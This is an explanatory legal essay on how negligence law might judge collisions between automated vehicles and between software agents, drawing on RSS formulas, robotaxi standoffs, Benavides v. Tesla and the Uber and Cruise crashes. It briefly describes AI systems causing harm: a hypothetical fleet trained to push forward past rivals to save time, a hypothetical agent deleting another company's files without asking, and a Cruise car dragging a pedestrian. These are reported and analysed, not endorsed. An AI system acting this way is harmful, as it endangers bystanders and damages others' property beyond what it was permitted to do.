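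Britain uses human drivers as the standard for licensing automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government published draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government considers this standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The government rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one.

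Nobody gave a clear definition of the lower standard either. The draft therefore lists ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and interacting safely with other road users. It sets no numerical target, because too few self-driving cars operate in Britain to produce meaningful statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane-keeping systems, comparing them with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

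The British consultation closed on 9 September, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expected the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. The statement is meant to help ministers decide which vehicles to allow on the road, so it will not set the test for a negligence claim. But the government thinks it could also help judge whether the driving in a particular collision met the standard, and a claimant's lawyer would quote it.

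Engineers have already described a careful human driver in numerical terms. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes the driver model in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The model uses time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or course. Once this falls below two seconds, the model driver brakes after a delay of 0.6 seconds. This standard is easy to check against a log, but it covers only when to brake, and Car A's mistake may have been to set off at all. Neighbouring parking bays are also so close together that the time to collision can be under two seconds almost as soon as a car starts to move.

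Judging a machine by human standards works best when it does something no attentive person would do, and badly when it can see or react better than any person. By those standards, a robotaxi with sensors on every side would escape blame for hitting an object in a human driver's blind spot, even though it had detected the object.

### A reasonable machine

Abbott would adopt a "reasonable computer" standard once computers are safer than people. In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph. If the self-driving version of the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet, he would hold even a human driver liable for hitting the child. Courts would apply the standard to machines too, so a claimant could compare a self-driving Audi's stopping distance with a self-driving Volvo's.

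Abbott does not settle whether to compare the machine with the one customary in the industry, the average one or the safest. The choice matters a great deal when only a handful of companies run driverless fleets, because in a market of six, two poor systems pull the average down a long way. Custom can also be too lax. Abbott cites *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in which ophthalmologists could not excuse a missed glaucoma test by pointing to the practice of their profession. But if every company had to match the safest system, one company's software improvement would immediately put all its rivals below the standard.

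Abbott partly solves that problem by holding human drivers to the computer's standard only if a computer was available and affordable and no regulation or other obstacle prevented its use. He also does not want to treat machines more harshly than people. By the same logic, company B would need a fair chance to copy an improvement before a court could blame it for not having it.

The evidence would also be hard to get. To show that a rival's car would have stopped, company A would need the rival to run its software on data from the scene, and that software may expect sensors that car B does not have. A could use its own software instead, but it would then have to persuade the court that a system that pulled out in front of a reversing car is a suitable standard for good driving.

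The previous version of car B's software is a better comparator because it used the same or very similar sensors, and company B should still have a copy. If the old version stops in the recorded scene and the new one does not, B made its car worse at this manoeuvre, and its staff will have to explain why they released the update. They could argue that the update reduced accidents overall. Abbott makes a similar argument about an imagined self-driving system that hits white cars more often than people do but has fewer accidents overall, which he would still prefer to human drivers.

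### Traffic law

Company A could avoid some of these arguments by showing that car B broke a traffic rule. In many American states, breaking a safety statute is itself a breach of the duty of care if the statute aims to prevent that kind of accident. Lawyers call this negligence *per se*. In England, failing to follow the Highway Code counts only as evidence of carelessness.

California has made violations easier to record. According to Greenberg Traurig, from 1 July 2026 police officers can send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operator when they see a car break a traffic rule with its driving system engaged, for example by making an illegal U-turn or passing a stopped school bus. The officer does not have to explain why the car did what it did. The state's motor vehicle department considers the notices when deciding on permits.

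A single notice would give a claimant limited help. It records what one officer observed, so the operator could still dispute it in a civil case, and in a car-park collision the officer usually arrives after the event. Notices will probably be more useful in showing a pattern. If company B had received 30 of them for careless reversing and changed nothing, A would have a strong argument that B's monitoring and updates were inadequate.

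Traffic rules are also vaguest where two cars have to work out who goes first. American codes typically forbid drivers to reverse, or to move off from a standstill, until they can do so with reasonable safety. Car A and car B may each have broken such a rule, if it applied in the car park at all, but the court would still have to decide what was reasonable. Similarly, many states forbid drivers to follow another car more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" but do not specify a distance.

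### Formal rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to supply the distance. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the duty of care into rules that a computer can check. It starts from five common-sense principles:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Never pull into another car's path recklessly.
3. Do not insist on priority when another driver fails to yield it.
4. Take extra care where the view is poor or blocked.
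5. Prevent a crash whenever that is possible without causing a different one.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − w² / 2c

- d is the gap between the rear car's front end and the front car's back end, and counts as zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's speed.
- t is the rear car's response time, between the moment the front car brakes and the moment the rear car starts to.
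- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply until it stops.
- c is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The formula subtracts the last term, the distance the front car covers while stopping, because the front car does not stop instantly.

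Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. The rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 10.25 m before reacting and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m, so the required gap is about 40 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the required gap to 22 m.

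A car following at 30 m was therefore too close under one setting and safe under the other. The result changes at a braking rate, b, of roughly 4.9 m/s². *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), a study of the model's logic, describes b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. So a decision about passengers' comfort could determine whether their car was following too closely.

Once someone has chosen the numbers, the formula still helps a court narrow down the cause of a crash. Suppose the court uses 6 m/s² and a car following at 30 m hit the one in front. According to the proof that goes with the formula, either the rear car reacted late, accelerated too hard before reacting or braked too gently, or the front car braked harder than 8 m/s² or rolled backwards. A good log could show which of these happened.

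Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. A high value for c makes the rear car safer but more timid. At the extreme, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example would raise the 40 m gap to 65 m. Mobileye has a commercial interest in a standard that protects developers who comply with it, but the argument for regulation is sound on this point, and it is stronger when both cars are autonomous.

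Suppose company A's car follows at exactly 22 m because A's engineers assumed that no car in front would brake harder than 8 m/s². Company B's engineers allowed their car to brake at 9 m/s², so in an emergency it stops in 22.2 m instead of 25 m. If A's car is accelerating at 2 m/s² when B's car makes an emergency stop, it hits B's car, even though it reacts in time and brakes at 6 m/s². Both cars did what their engineers intended. As with the two satellites that dodge into each other, the companies needed an agreement.

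Hasuo reads a rule of liability into RSS, under which the party that broke the principles is liable and a car that followed them is not responsible for the accident. A court is unlikely to go that far, because the principles are informal, as he says, and someone still has to judge whether a car cut in "recklessly" or could have avoided a crash. The proof also assumes that the car measures the gap and the speeds correctly. A car that measures a 30 m gap when the true gap is 15 m may apply the rule perfectly and still be the product of careless testing.

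Weather adds another difficulty because, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-CASE*, no single set of safety limits suits all conditions. Limits that are safe on dry asphalt are unsafe on ice, and limits cautious enough for ice make a car needlessly slow everywhere else. In their system, a model that processes images and language labels the road surface dry, wet or snowy every two seconds, and the software adjusts the limits to match. The system completed every trial in simulation. But if the model labels an icy road as wet, the car will follow its formal rule with the wrong limits. The claimant then still has to examine how the company trained and tested a neural network, despite the formal rule.

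Even the rule that the rear car is responsible for a rear-end collision needs exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that stops at a safe distance in front of another, then reverses very fast into a parking space, so that the rear car hits it. They think that, by common sense, the reversing car may be responsible. When two cars in a lane move towards each other, both should slow down under their model, and the one going the wrong way should brake harder. This rule suits roads better than car parks, which may have no lanes or set direction of travel.

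### Care towards other machines

The three-way standoff that Herger described shows what can happen when no rule decides which robotaxi gives way. It took place in October 2026 on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars along both sides. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward and would not yield, while Tesla's Cybercab repeatedly tried to reverse out of the way without breaking the deadlock. The article adds that cars from different companies cannot communicate with each other, whereas human drivers would settle the matter with a look or a wave.

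A few days later, a passenger in another Cybercab posted photographs of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car. He said that it had turned right at the lights into the wrong lane while a second Waymo came up behind (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). If the passenger is right, the Waymo in front was clearly at fault under traffic law. Traffic law is much less helpful for the narrow street, where no car was in the wrong lane and each was entitled to be there.

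Neither incident led to a reported collision, and a court would be unlikely to compensate Tesla for a few lost minutes. The incidents matter for later cases because they make accidents in such standoffs foreseeable. Suppose that in the next one the Cybercab reverses, as it did in October, and hits a car behind it while the other robotaxi is still creeping forward. A careful human in the Cybercab would have checked behind, and a careful human facing it would have stopped and left it some room. Both companies could be at fault by the standard of a careful human driver, and neither could plausibly claim that the standoff was unforeseeable.

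Standing still is not always the careful choice. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked people to label 1,275 combinations of a driving scene and a possible action. An action was "safe" if it was legal and physically safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, and "reasonable" if it was safe and a reasonable driver would probably choose it. They note that staying stopped is the safest policy but is not competent driving. That description fits a robotaxi that blocks a street because no move is perfectly safe.

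They also tested whether a model could make these judgments. Without examples, GPT-4o labelled 37% of the reasonable actions as unsafe. After seeing comparable scenes, including real crash reports, it recognised 53% of the reasonable actions, up from 24%, but the share of unsafe actions it caught fell from 72% to 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Still, a company that offers a model's opinion that its car behaved reasonably should expect questions about the model's error rates.

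Care towards another machine probably includes learning how it behaves. People already give a learner driver extra room when they see the plates, and a robotaxi can recognise a Waymo or a Cybercab at least as easily. The Hand formula supports this because the precaution would cost little more than the engineers' time. The companies' cars pass each other every day, so each company can build tests from its own recordings. Once its rivals' cars are common, a company would struggle to justify having tested its software only against simulated human drivers.

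A company that finds its rivals' cars always give way could also exploit this by training its own cars to push forward and save time, which works until they meet another fleet trained the same way. The British draft principles would count against this, since under them cars should behave predictably and interact safely with all road users. However, the principles do not cover how two machines should agree on who goes first. Until such a rule exists, a claimant's best evidence would be a document showing that the company knew its cars were pushing forward and kept the setting because it shortened trips.

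### Trading programs and software agents

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute rather than a negligence case, the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whose knowledge counts when two programs deal with each other. B2C2 used a program to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine's staff, the exchange's program stopped placing orders, leaving few orders on the exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for when there were too few orders to go by. It was 10 bitcoin for one unit of another cryptocurrency, ether, or about 250 times the going rate. While forcibly closing some customers' loss-making positions, the exchange's software bought about 309 ether from B2C2 for about 3,092 bitcoin.

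Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake, since no buyer would knowingly have paid such a price. That defence depends on what the other side knew about the mistake. Because programs cannot know anything, the majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought the mistake was obvious.

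The disagreement resembles the choice facing company A. The majority examined what a person knew and chose before the event, while Mance judged the event itself as a reasonable human would have seen it. Mance's approach is better for a price of 250 times the market rate, but the majority's is more predictable for businesses that trade by program.

The court relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and left open how the law should treat software that learns. Determinism may be the wrong test, because a neural network with fixed weights can also be deterministic even though its developer may not know what it will do with a new input. The case was manageable because a person had picked the number 10 and could explain why. If a learned system had arrived at the price, the judges might have found that the programmer had never thought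 about it. That matters less in negligence, where a company is also judged on what it ought to have known.

No court or legislature appears to have set a specific standard of care for software agents that damage each other's systems. The general law of negligence applies, and the standards used in road cases are some help in applying it. For example, two companies might share online storage for a joint project. Company A's agent, told to free up space, deletes files that company B's agent is still writing. B's agent then tries to restore them and overwrites A's records.

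A careful human administrator would have asked before deleting and made a backup first. A comparison with other agents would be shaky, because the products change every few months and no custom has had time to settle. There is also no traffic code, only the project's terms and whatever permissions each company gave its agent. But a formal rule is easier to write here than on the road. Programmers have long used locks, which stop one program from changing a file while another is using it, and locks don't depend on disputed braking rates. A backup takes so little effort that omitting it would usually fail Hand's test.

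Company B could therefore find it easier to prove breach here than after a collision between cars. Damage is harder to prove than breach, because courts disagree about whether lost data count as damaged property. If a judge treats the loss as purely economic, B will probably recover nothing unless a clause in the project contract allows it.

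## What vehicle crash lawsuits have proved so far

Lawsuits over automated driving often settle before a court has to choose between these standards. *Benavides v. Tesla* has gone furthest. In August 2025, a Miami jury found the carmaker partly responsible for a young woman's death. Unlike in company A's dispute with company B, a human was at the wheel and the victims were outside the car. But like A, the claimants faced an opponent that controlled the crash data, and they had to connect the collision to engineering decisions made long before it.

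### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane country road that meets another at a T-junction with a stop sign. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed. It was a "Level 2" driver-assistance system, meaning the driver must supervise it at all times. Its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

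McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later agreed that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds away at the speed he was going.

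The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the two sides accepted most of these facts before trial. They also agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm about them or apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert and did not log a reason.

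### Tesla's choices

Benavides Leon's sister sued on behalf of the estate in 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. McGee settled their claims against him separately. Their claims against Tesla relied mainly on strict product liability. Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by a defence law firm. That left the claims of defective design and failure to warn.

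Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second compares the design with a safer alternative. It is so similar to a negligence test that the arguments made under it are also useful to company A.

The claimants' engineer, Alan Moore, said that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, had recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. Electrek's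 *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that map data in McGee's car marked the area as a restricted Autosteer zone. The 45 mph limit also suggests that the software already treated this road differently from a highway, so blocking Autosteer there would probably not have needed much new technology.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by location. Unlike Tesla's cars, the CT6 let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla added that a restriction would have kept a safety feature off many roads and slowed the collection of data for improving it. The comparison is a fair point about industry custom, but Tesla's manual weakens it by telling drivers where not to use the feature. A company that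 gives such a warning has already judged the risk in those places and has to explain why it left the feature available there.

The second complaint was about driver monitoring. Autopilot checked for attention by measuring the driver's force on the steering wheel. After three warnings it disabled itself for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He responded by pulling over, putting the car in Park and starting again, and was back on Autopilot in two and a half minutes on average. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that killed Benavides Leon, and one more warning chime would have caused a second.

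Moore proposed suspending Autopilot for a week after each strikeout, a measure Tesla later introduced. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know if Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom found this persuasive but left it to the jury. The objection is weaker than it seems. If McGee had kept the same driving habits, he would either have started the drive under suspension or lost Autopilot when he struck out on the way. If the threat of suspension had changed his habits, he would have been paying more attention.

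McGee might still have reached for a phone in a car without Autopilot. Moore accepted that other drivers run the same stop sign unaided, and the claimants' other main expert, Mary Cummings, admitted that any firm opinion on what McGee would have done was speculative. Bloom held that expert evidence must be reliable but need not be certain. The claimants could therefore put a but-for argument to the jury, though it rested on a guess about McGee's behaviour.

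Their third design complaint, that the car should have warned McGee or braked, comes closest to addressing why the software acted as it did. Tesla answered that the car detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. The emergency braking in use was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, because braking for everything near the road would produce false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. Moore himself never concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

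The car had recognised the obstacle and did nothing because of a design decision that Tesla could explain in a few sentences, so nobody had to look inside a neural network to resolve the case. Company A's problem in the car park is harder if car B saw car A but mispredicted what it would do, because no engineer chose that prediction.

Tesla's marketing was relevant to all three complaints. A Tesla commercial had said of a moving car, "The car is driving itself." There was no evidence that McGee saw it, and he did not think statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had affected his purchase. But he believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car. Bloom allowed Musk's general statements about Autopilot as evidence of what an ordinary consumer would expect. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. None of this would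 help company A much, because it did not rely on B's advertisements when its car drove into B's.

### The foot on the accelerator

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, and Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while he did so. It tested the top-rated models and found none that could have avoided the collision in the same conditions. About 66 seconds before impact, the dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

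The data complicated the defence. Both sides agreed that McGee never pressed the accelerator by more than 20%, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. Autopilot was still steering. They disagreed about whether his acceleration had switched off the emergency braking.

Tesla had a good defense against the complaint about braking, because the driver was pressing the accelerator. That defense was weaker against the other two complaints, which were about whether Autopilot should have been available at all to this driver on this road. Tesla argued that the crash would have happened even with a location limit or better monitoring. The jury evidently disagreed, at least in part.

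### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packages video and sensor records into a "collision snapshot" and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into an augmented video that marks what the system detected and its planned path. The claimants began asking for crash data and this video in May 2023. Tesla gave them camera footage and some logs but said it had never received the snapshot.

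In August 2024, the claimants obtained the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. They turned to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger updates that overwrote the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy of its memory. In October, he took a few minutes to find data that the car had marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

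He then built the augmented video that the jury saw. In one frame the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away, and in a later frame it detects a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while the planned path runs straight through the parked truck. The claimants also said the logs showed that radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

A car travelling at 62 mph needs roughly 160 feet to stop on a dry road if it brakes hard immediately, so a system that first reacted at 170 feet would barely have stopped the car in time. A system that reacted at 350 feet would have had nearly four seconds, enough to stop comfortably or at least to sound an alarm. But these figures don't settle whether Tesla should have connected the detection to the brakes.

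Both sides said the video supported their case. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that it showed McGee had time to react, and that Tesla would have been glad to have it earlier. The claimants' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stressed that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. According to Electrek, Schreiber also said the steering data showed McGee's hands were off the wheel. Tesla says the car detected them on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. The recording narrowed the dispute over what happened but did not help settle what should have happened.

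Tesla explained the missing snapshot by saying that it had searched its indexes for the identifiers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent anything. Smith told the reporters that the company had been "clumsy" and described a "perfect storm".

A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken deliberate steps to delete the copy in its central database. A technician who helped the police in June 2019 swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it. The police investigator said that when he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, the lawyer told him to write a letter instead and told him what to put in it.

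The claimants asked Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused both in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), issued that April. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and the claimants now had everything they had asked for, three months before trial. But she did find a "negligent failure" to locate the data in time, and made Tesla pay the costs of recovering and analysing it.

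Some later reports describe a harsher ruling. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. That finding appears to come from a different case, about a Model 3 that hit two trees near Coral Gables in 2021 and burned. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) covers that case, in which the judge was Michael Robinson.

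### The verdict

On 1 August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* puts total compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed its 33% share, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

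It is unclear which argument persuaded the jury. A law professor writing in Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* thinks the jurors accepted the complaints about restricted roads and driver monitoring. That is plausible, but Tesla points out that the verdict doesn't show its basis, and argues that the company deserves a new trial if even one of the theories lacked evidence.

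The punitive award is the part of the verdict most relevant to negligence, because it required the jurors to judge how Tesla behaved. They needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for other people's safety. To prove negligence, Company A would have to show much less, and to a lower standard of proof.

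The dispute over the data may have influenced this finding. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but by then the jury had heard a great deal about it, and she let the claimants argue that it showed Tesla knew its design was defective. Cummings later told the press she thought the jury had understood the punitive damages to be for covering up data. If she is right, the $200 million award is weaker evidence about Tesla's engineering decisions than it seems.

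### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a joint brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to strike out the punitive damages or cut them to three times the "net" compensation.

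Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensation in cases like this one. If compensation means the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the award would stand. If it means the net amount Tesla owes, which is a third of that, the cap is about $128 million, and Tesla's total bill would fall by more than $70 million to roughly $170 million. Tesla argues that it should pay no punitive damages, relying on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow them on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) likewise argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

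The more important argument for later claimants is about industry custom. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a brief by business groups opposing any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. NetChoice, a technology trade association that joined the brief, says that the award judged a 2019 car by later standards. Under Florida law, juries must consider the state of the art when the product was made, so hindsight is a real danger. But a rule that a feature must be common before anyone can be liable for omitting it would allow the excuse that the ophthalmologists in *Helling v. Carey* tried without success.

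The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's page. Until the court rules, the verdict shows what one jury accepted, and its legal weight is uncertain.

### Cases that turned on the driving

Before *Benavides*, Tesla won two jury trials over alleged Autopilot defects, both in California in 2023. In each, the claimants said the system had steered the car off course. One of the drivers had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

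In these three trials, claimants lost when they blamed the software's driving and won when they blamed the company's choices. That difference may not explain the results, because three trials are very few and the victims differed too. The California claimants had been inside the cars, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who "didn't sign up", as Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in self-driving car safety, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The law also treats the two groups differently. A driver who was 67% to blame would have recovered nothing in most American states, however badly Tesla had behaved. Company A is more like the driver here than the bystander, because its own car was moving and hit the other one.

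*Nilsson v. General Motors* might have tested a negligence claim based on the car's driving itself. Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco in December 2017 when a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt, which GM's subsidiary Cruise was testing with a person in the driver's seat, began to change lanes and then moved back. They collided, and he fell. His complaint, filed in January 2018, pleaded simple negligence and described the car itself as driving carelessly, much as one would describe a human driver. GM disputed his account, and the police report had blamed Nilsson for unsafely passing on the right. The parties settled later that year on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided whether a claimant such as company A can take the shortcut of proving negligence from a car's manoeuvre, without finding a careless person behind it.

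In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee, by contrast, never pressed the pedal beyond 20%, and Autopilot kept steering. A complete override seems to leave little of the system's own behaviour to blame. A claimant would do better to argue that Tesla should have designed the car to limit acceleration towards an obstacle, which would again be a claim about a company's choice.

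### What settlements hide

A settlement normally ends the claimant's power to demand documents, and in Nilsson's case it left the public with two competing accounts of a lane change. Two other crashes also led to settlements, but a great deal of technical evidence still became public.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own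 emergency braking while its system was driving.

Most of that list would be useful to a negligence claimant. It might have been hard to explain why the software's classification flickered, but nobody would have needed to, because people decided to discard the movement history, add the pause and leave out jaywalkers. The NTSB put the immediate cause down to the test operator, who had been watching a programme on her phone, and named Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. No court weighed Uber's choices against the operator's in the way the Miami jury weighed Tesla's against McGee's.

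The Cruise case came closer to two vehicles sharing the blame. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned and later published found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise could blame the human driver for the first injury but hardly for the dragging.

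Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, and again there was no judgment. Within weeks of the crash, the company lost its permit to run driverless cars in California, partly because the state found it had withheld information about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Settlement kept the technical evidence in *Nilsson* private. Evidence still came out despite settlements in the Uber and Cruise cases, where investigators had their own powers and someone had died or been severely injured. Claimants may not be able to use all such evidence, since federal law bars the NTSB's conclusions about cause from damages suits, though courts can usually admit its investigators' factual findings.

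None of these disputes was between two driverless fleets, so company A would be asking a court to do something that courts were not asked to do in *Benavides*, *Nilsson* and the others. It would also have less help, because federal investigators are unlikely to spend a year on a dented corner. The Miami claimants were also lucky that the car's computers had been in police custody for five years, outside Tesla's control. greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the same data from a crash today. After a bump in a car park, car B and its computer would go back to company B's depot.

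## Decision logs and what they can prove

Company B's depot computer may hold a decision log, a time-stamped record of what the car sensed, predicted, considered and did. Company A needs that log to show what went wrong, and B needs it for its own claim against A. American law requires only parts of such a log, so its contents depend mostly on what B's engineers chose to record.

### What each layer can show

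Suppose the engineers recorded everything, and A obtains the log entry for two seconds before contact, when car A was still standing to the right of car B. The table's layers follow the stages of a system like Waymo's, and the figures are invented.

| Layer | Car B's entry | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Camera images, lidar and radar returns | Causation: what there was to see |
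| Detected objects | Car, 2 m to the right, stationary | Causation: whether sensing failed |
| Predicted paths | Car stays put 94%, moves off 6% | Breach, together with many other entries |
| Manoeuvres and scores | Keep reversing 0.81, stop 0.77 | Breach, and whether a small change would have prevented the crash |
| Command sent | Reverse at 1 m/s | Causation: software or brakes |
| Software version | Release 10.4 | Breach: what the company had tested and knew |
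| Remote human help | None requested | Breach by an employee |

None of this bears on duty, which B is unlikely to dispute. The bent corner proves the damage, though a record of the impact would help if B claimed the dent was already there.

Raw sensor data would help the expert who could not choose between a skipped test and a freak reflection, because it would show whether there was a reflection at all. An engineer also needs this data to rerun the situation with one thing changed.

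The list of detected objects helps A decide whose conduct to examine. If it places car A correctly, the sensors were working, and whoever maintains them is probably not at fault. If car A is missing, the cause may be a misaligned sensor or a network that could not recognise a car at that angle, and the raw data should help show which.

Car B's log shows that it gave car A a 6% chance of moving off. That one forecast proves very little, even though A did move off, because events with a 6% chance happen about one time in 17. A's side needs to see every occasion on which B's fleet gave a neighbour in that position about a 6% chance of moving off. If there were 2,000 and the neighbour moved off about 120 times, the forecasts were sound. If it moved off 600 times, the software was underestimating the risk fivefold, and B's staff could have found that out by counting.

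Even a sound forecast doesn't explain why car B kept reversing. If one in ten of those departures ended in a $5,000 collision, continuing to reverse saved a few seconds at an average cost of $30. The scores show how the software weighed the time saved against the risk. If engineers set the weights by hand, A can ask who chose them, and if training set them, A can ask how heavily B rewarded speed. Because the scores for stopping and reversing were so close, A can also argue that a modest change would have prevented the crash. An end-to-end system may not produce a list of options to examine.

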